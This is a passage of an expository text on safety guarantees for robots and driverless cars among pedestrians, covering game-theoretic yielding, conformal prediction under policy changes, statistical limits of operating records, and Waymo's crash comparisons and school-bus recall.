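The planner in the second row predicted individuals more crudely than the one in the first, but it was unsafe less than half as often. This supports Trautman's claim that modelling cooperation matters more than predicting each person precisely. The planner with separate predictions often tried to creep along the walls, and the robot could not steer accurately enough to do this safely.

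The totals exaggerate the difference because a larger share of the joint planners' runs took place in sparse crowds. If the planner in the third row had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the one in the first, and kept its own failure rate at each density, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. In crowds denser than 0.8 people per square metre, 15 of the 16 runs with separate predictions were unsafe, and so were all five runs of the best joint planner. Human operators steering the robot remotely did better than the planners at every density.

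### Someone who does not yield

Trautman rejects as dangerous a model in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses, because it treats the crowd as something the robot controls. The joint model predicts that the robot and the people around it will both adjust. If a person keeps walking straight at the robot, the observations gradually outweigh this prediction, and the robot goes around the person.

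This correction takes time. The dining-hall robot could stop almost instantly, but a car travelling at 17 mph needs about 6.4 metres to stop, using the earlier braking figures. If the driver or the software detects only at five metres that a pedestrian is not going to yield, it is too late to stop before reaching them.

A contingency plan can limit this risk, because only one of its branches has to rely on people making room. The robot can then approach the group in the corridor before a gap exists, slowly enough to stop if none opens.

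### Planning as a game

Game theory describes situations in which each side's best action depends on what the other does. Suppose a robot and a person reach a narrow doorway at the same time. Whoever waits loses 4 seconds, and a collision is as bad for each as losing 100 seconds. They collide if each expects the other to wait, and both stand still if each expects the other to go.

A *leader-follower* model settles this by assuming that the person sees the robot's action $u_R$ and chooses the best response to it. With costs $C_R$ for the robot and $C_H$ for the person, the robot solves

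$$\min_{u_R}\; C_R\bigl(u_R,\,u_H^*(u_R)\bigr), \qquad u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\min_{u_H} C_H(u_R,u_H).$$

If the robot goes, the person waits, because they prefer losing 4 seconds to losing 100. The robot therefore always goes first. This is the same kind of reasoning as "everyone gives way", except that the person yields out of self-interest.

The prediction depends on the person seeing the robot, understanding what it is about to do and wanting to avoid a collision. Someone looking at a phone does not see the robot, and a child who enjoys making it stop may not want to avoid a collision. If there is a 10% chance that the person will walk on regardless, going first has an expected loss of 10, compared with 4 for waiting. The robot should go first only if this chance is below 4%.

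The robot can learn more about whether a person will yield by edging forward. Suppose a person who would yield slows down in response nine times out of ten, while one who would walk on slows down only one time in ten. If the person slows down, the chance that they will walk on falls from 10% to 1.2%, just as one clear reading reduced the chance of a pit at the fork. But unlike a pit, which does not change when a sensor inspects it, a person may speed up when they see the robot move.

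People also try to predict what the machine will do. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that pedestrians were more willing to cross when a vehicle explicitly signalled that it would yield, and that they perceived late, abrupt braking as aggressive. Braking early and gently may also help traffic flow, because the car may not have to stop completely before speeding up again.

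*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) includes the person's beliefs and intentions in the state of the game. The machine cannot see these, but its actions can change them. The paper extends the idea to chatbots with the example of a child who asks for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends a bowl without saying it should be microwave-safe, the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. Checking whether the advice is harmful in itself would miss this harm, because it comes from how the child responds to the advice.

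Bajcsy and Fisac argue that a machine should be able to keep people safe under any conceivable behaviour, including suitably pessimistic cases. This brings back the worst-case pursuit game and its excessive caution. They suggest using models trained on human behaviour to set limits that fit the situation, but how to make those limits pessimistic enough without making the machine too cautious remains an open problem.

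### A new policy makes old recordings outdated

Recordings of people near a machine show how they responded to the policy it had at the time. In 2025, Waymo changed how its cars drive. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes cars that start rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has almost cleared the road. In an interview published by WUKY (2025), a reporter said Waymo had deliberately made its cars "more confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic. Pedestrians used to the old behaviour may respond differently to the new one.

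Conformal prediction can cause the same problem by itself. If its radius makes the robot keep a larger distance, people respond to the new distance, so the prediction errors change. If the designer records people again and adjusts the distance, people may change their behaviour again.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) measured this effect with simulated vehicles that had to cross paths. They compared a margin calibrated once with one recalibrated over four rounds, using the same total number of recordings. The table shows how often a vehicle was outside its predicted region, and how often the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

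| Method | Two vehicles: missed (limit 15%) | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: missed (limit 10%) | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated each round | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and predictor retrained each round | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once was far too cautious with two vehicles and sometimes led to deadlock. With three vehicles, all using margins, it missed four times as often as intended. A designer therefore can't correct for the shift by always adding a little to the margin or always subtracting a little from it.

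Binny and Dixit prove that repeated recalibration settles if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next one. In the three-vehicle test, the version without retraining appeared to settle after four rounds, but its margins started changing again when they ran it longer. Their guarantee applies only once the process has settled, so it does not protect people during the earlier rounds.

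### Keeping the guarantee when the policy changes

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep every round safe. They use *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, which enlarges the usual radius enough to cover any change in behaviour up to a known limit. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a radius large enough to make the first policy safe.
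2. Run the current policy many times and calculate a radius $q$ from the prediction errors, as in ordinary conformal prediction.
3. Find a number $\beta$ that limits how far people's paths can shift for each unit of change in the policy.
4. Before changing from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$, enlarge the radius to
$$r' = q+\beta\,\lVert \pi'-\pi\rVert.$$
5. Plan with the new radius, run the new policy and repeat from step 2.

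The norm measures the largest change in the robot's controls at any step. Suppose $q$ is 0.8 metres, $\beta$ is 0.5 metres per metre per second, and the new policy changes the robot's velocity by at most 1 metre per second. The new radius is then $0.8+0.5\times1=1.3$ metres. A pedestrian who would have been within 0.8 metres of the prediction under the old policy can be at most 1.3 metres from it under the new one.

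There is still a circularity in step 4, since the planner needs the radius to find the new policy and the new policy to find the radius. It can search for a radius that satisfies the condition, trying out the resulting policies before using any of them. A quicker way is to use a second limit, on how much the policy changes for each metre of radius. Multiplying this limit by $\beta$ gives the *gain* $\kappa$. If $q$ is no larger than the current radius $r$, the new radius is

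$$r'=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

With a current radius of 2 metres, $q=0.8$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the new radius is 1.2 metres, so it shrinks only part of the way towards the 0.8 metres that the data support. If $q$ is larger than $r$, the radius has to grow by more than the difference, because growing it changes people's behaviour again. With $r=0.8$, $q=1$ and the same gain, it grows to 1.2 metres. If the gain is 1 or more, the limits no longer guarantee that any larger radius will be enough, because each extra metre could shift people's paths by at least a metre.

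### Results with a pedestrian and quadcopters

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian moved away when the car came near, but the predictor did not account for this and projected a straight walk. The target was to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs, with 1,000 runs before each update.

The radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at the target. With recalibration but without the extra term, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds, then recovered as the radius settled. A radius of about 0.54 metres, calculated once and never updated, also led to coverage near zero. The missed predictions did not necessarily mean collisions, because the simulated pedestrian's unexpected movements were away from the car.

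In the second test, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and 1.02 after five. Coverage stayed above 90%, and a score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. However, the quadcopter also avoided collisions under every other method tested. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions in a group where every member did so. The test therefore shows that the method can reduce unnecessary caution, but doesn't show that it prevents crashes.

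A 90% success rate is low for a car near pedestrians, and a stricter target needs much more data. To give 95% confidence in the calibration, the method lowers the permitted failure rate by $\sqrt{\ln(20)/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs. With 1,000 runs, it replaces 10% with 6.1% and uses the 939th smallest error. For a 1% failure rate, it would need about 15,000 runs before every update. The 95% confidence applies to each update separately, so the risk of a bad calibration adds up over many updates.

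### Can anyone know how strongly people react?

The guarantee depends most on $\beta$. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive $\beta$ from limits on how strongly each step of a person's movement depends on the previous step and on the robot. These effects accumulate. If a difference in the person's position can grow by 5% per step, the total effect is 209 times that of a single step after 50 steps, and about 2,610 times after 100. A valid upper limit can therefore be far too large to use. The designer can instead estimate $\beta$ from data, but the estimate may miss the strongest reactions, and the safety proof requires a true upper limit.

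A sudden change of mind may have no such limit. Suppose a pedestrian crosses only if the approaching car is at least four seconds away. A car 40 metres away at 9.9 metres per second leaves just over four seconds, so the pedestrian crosses. At 10.1 metres per second, it leaves just under four, so they stay on the kerb. After three seconds of walking at 1.4 metres per second, the two possible positions are 4.2 metres apart. The speeds differ by only 0.2 metres per second, so $\beta$ would have to be at least 21. If both speeds were ten times closer to the threshold of 10 metres per second, $\beta$ would have to be at least 210, and the required value keeps growing without limit as the speeds get closer to the threshold.

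The first policy also has to be safe before anyone has data about how people react to it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing a radius large enough for any policy the robot might use. In a crowd, that radius may cover the whole floor, so the robot would freeze before collecting its first recording.

These conditions are easier to meet when the other agents are machines whose programs the designer knows. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) apply the same robust step to teams of robots. They derive conditions under which the designer can limit the effect of a changed margin by analysing the robots' motion and shared algorithms, an analysis that is not possible for pedestrians.

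### Learning to take advantage of a cautious machine

People can also change their behaviour while the policy stays the same. If a car always yields, a pedestrian or driver who goes first saves time and takes little risk. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites an analysis by Millard-Ball that predicts many people will exploit this. It also describes a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an automated vehicle. The researchers attributed this to drivers exploiting the vehicle's defensive behaviour.

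Other, less direct evidence suggests the same. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs because she knows the Waymo will stop. Stated intentions and one driver's account cannot show how common such behaviour is. Several studies of recorded traffic found that drivers leave shorter gaps behind automated vehicles, but *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) notes that one study questions these findings and offers other explanations. Drivers may also follow closely because they find the car in front predictable.

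Most of these studies compare automated and human-driven vehicles, so they do not show whether people learn to exploit the machines over time. *Game over for automated vehicles* addresses this with surveys and video recordings repeated over several months at shuttle trials in Kongsberg and Oslo, Norway. Pedestrians' interactions with the shuttles changed very little, but cyclists seemed to take increasing advantage of the shuttles' defensive driving. Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth, in *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, followed 21 people over three sessions and noted that long-term effects had received little intensive research.

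More assertive driving could discourage people from exploiting the car's caution by stepping out in front of it, but only if they believe the car might not stop. If they keep stepping out, the car still has to brake, and it has less room to do so if it has been driving as if they would wait.

The robust method's guarantee also doesn't cover gradual learning. Its extra margin is proportional to the change in policy, so it is zero if the policy stays the same. A radius calibrated in spring could be too small by autumn, even if nobody has changed the software.

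## What a record of operation can show

Once machines are in use, their operator can count accidents and near misses, and may notice that people have started to behave differently. Measuring accident rates this way requires no model, and the rates include the effects of faulty sensors, software bugs and anything else the designers overlooked. But they are averages over the situations the machines encountered, whereas a guarantee derived from a model covers every situation that meets its premises, including situations that have never occurred.

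A single accident can refute a guarantee. If a proof rules out collisions and the machine still hits someone, either a premise was false or the software did not match the proof. An accident-free record does much less to confirm a guarantee. SafeRTS, for example, had a perfect record among moving obstacles even though its theorem did not apply there. The premises of a guarantee show which parts of a record matter; for example, a braking assumption tested only on dry roads is still untested for winter.

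### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has the same chance $p$ of harm, independently of the others. The chance of no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np$ reaches 3.0. After $n$ trials without harm, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show by operation alone that a factory robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, its maker would need three million hours without one. If the true rate were higher, a record that clean would occur less than 5% of the time. Three million hours is 342 years for a single robot, or about four months for a thousand robots working day and night.

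For cars, the natural comparison is the death rate with human drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles.

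The test is hard to pass, since a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 272 million miles without a death. Each death raises the required distance, as the table shows. Its last column uses a local benchmark, calculated from figures that *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives for human drivers in Waymo's cities.

| Deaths or fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, national rate | Miles needed, local rate |
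|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

The local rate is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the national rate, partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes instead of deaths. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death and the local rate counts two vehicles. The local rate also covers only urban areas and leaves out motorways.

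Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, so it would fall just short of the national test even with no deaths. It does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too small for statistical significance. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death.

### New software and new cities

The rule of three assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but a new software version may drive differently from the old one. Waymo added roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months to collect 272 million miles. Waymo pools miles from all versions to get enough data and relies on tests before each release to show that the new version is safe.

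Insurers face the same difficulty when they set a price for a fleet that is moving to a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, calculates how much weight an estimate for one city should give to that city's own record, with the rest going to the average of all cities. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, Jang finds weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so even where the cars already drive, more than half of the estimate has to come from the average.

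Austin illustrates how little an early record can show. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate there 3% above that of human drivers, but they had only two crashes to go on. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the observed rate to more than three times it. By June 2026, after 21 million miles, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than its benchmark for human drivers.

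### Driverless cars and human drivers

The most recent large comparison is Waymo's own, which covers all 271.3 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported in September that Waymo had for the first time expressed the result as a number of injury crashes avoided, which it put at 841. The company counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of fault. The benchmark comes from police records in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo raises the benchmark to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

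Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Many of the incidents that companies must report are trivial, so the three researchers read the descriptions and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes.

The table compares the two studies. The intervals for Waymo's figures follow from its crash counts, treating the benchmark as exact.

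| Crash type | Waymo: injury crashes, actual and expected | Reduction (95% interval) | IIHS: crashes | Difference from human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 183 and 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) | 64 | 68% lower (60 to 75% lower) |
| Pedestrian | 7 and 93 | 93% (84 to 97%) | 1 | 76% lower (97% lower to 69% higher) |
| Cyclist | 9 and 65 | 86% (74 to 94%) | 3 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |
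| Intersection or side impact | 15 and 404 | 96% (94 to 98%) | 23 | 61% lower (41 to 74% lower) |
| Rear-end | 88 and 169 | 48% (36 to 58%) | 19 | 70% lower (53 to 81% lower) |
| Single vehicle | 2 and 72 | 97% (90 to 99.7%) | 4 | 85% lower (60 to 94% lower) |

Both studies found a large overall reduction, but for pedestrians and cyclists the strong evidence comes only from Waymo, because the IIHS sample is too small to show whether the cars are better or worse than human drivers. The Santa Monica crash is presumably one of Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes, and a low total does not show whether the car's speed was reasonable there.

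The reductions are uneven in a way that fits the theory of safe distances, since a car can control the gap in front of it much better than the gap behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, and that second result could be due to chance. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crash reports from all operators and found that driverless cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle from behind.

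### Objections to the comparisons

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues count 1.27. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first figure and 47% below the second. Much of the difference between the benchmarks arises because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and busy districts, and because the IIHS study covers a wider urban area. The lower benchmark is unfair to Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that people might not report to the police.

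Another objection is that average human driving is too low a standard. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this point in its headline and suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain why the IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating a benchmark that includes drunk and distracted drivers does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them.

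Many driverless cars also have nobody inside who could get hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Jang estimates from crash reports that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injuries. Empty cars do not explain everything, because airbags inflate in them too, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag inflated.

The operators themselves write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, these points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7. Human readers may be less easily misled, but Teoh and colleagues call their judgements subjective. They had to leave out other companies because only Waymo published the mileage they needed, so a good result for Waymo is not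 evidence about its competitors.

### The school buses

U.S. drivers generally must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped bus, close to students getting off. Because the fleet had passed 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, the regulator concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

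NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, describes how a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had updated all affected cars by 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

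The Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, and the NTSB is investigating others from 12 and 14 January 2026. By then the district had counted 24 in total (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update. The fleet was growing and schools had started to look for violations, so this does not prove that the update made things worse.

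Crash statistics could not have revealed the fault, because they leave out cars that illegally pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each car meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in 50, and hits a child in one of every 2,000 illegal passes. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would illegally pass about 540 buses and have a 76% chance of hitting no children. Hitting one child would lower the reduction in pedestrian injuries only from 93% to 91%.

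*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. To judge this record, we would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met, which would be fewer in summer, when schools close. If the cars had stopped correctly for all of 1,000 buses, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the violation rate, with 95% confidence. Citations also omit violations that no camera or police officer recorded.

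### Testing the premises directly

An operator can learn faster by counting failed premises than by counting injuries, because a premise can fail many times before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a planner assumes that pedestrians never accelerate at more than 2 m/s², and the cars record 40 people exceeding that limit in a million encounters. The designer can then add a failure rate of about 40 per million encounters to the risk that remains when the premises hold. The operator could also use the logs to count how often the brakes were weaker than the model assumed, or how often the car had no fallback plan. The crash comparisons above do not include such counts.

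The cars can record only the people they detect, so these counts omit anyone the sensors miss unless a collision or another witness reveals them. The counts may also include few dangerous cases. If only 500 of a million encounters involve a child coming out from behind a parked vehicle, and none of those children exceeds the limit, the data are still consistent with a rate of 0.6% among such children. The counts also go out of date if new software changes how people respond to the cars.

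No finite record can establish a worst-case premise. By the rule of three, a million encounters without a violation are still consistent with a rate of three violations per million. At that rate, a fleet with ten million encounters a week would average 30 violations a week.
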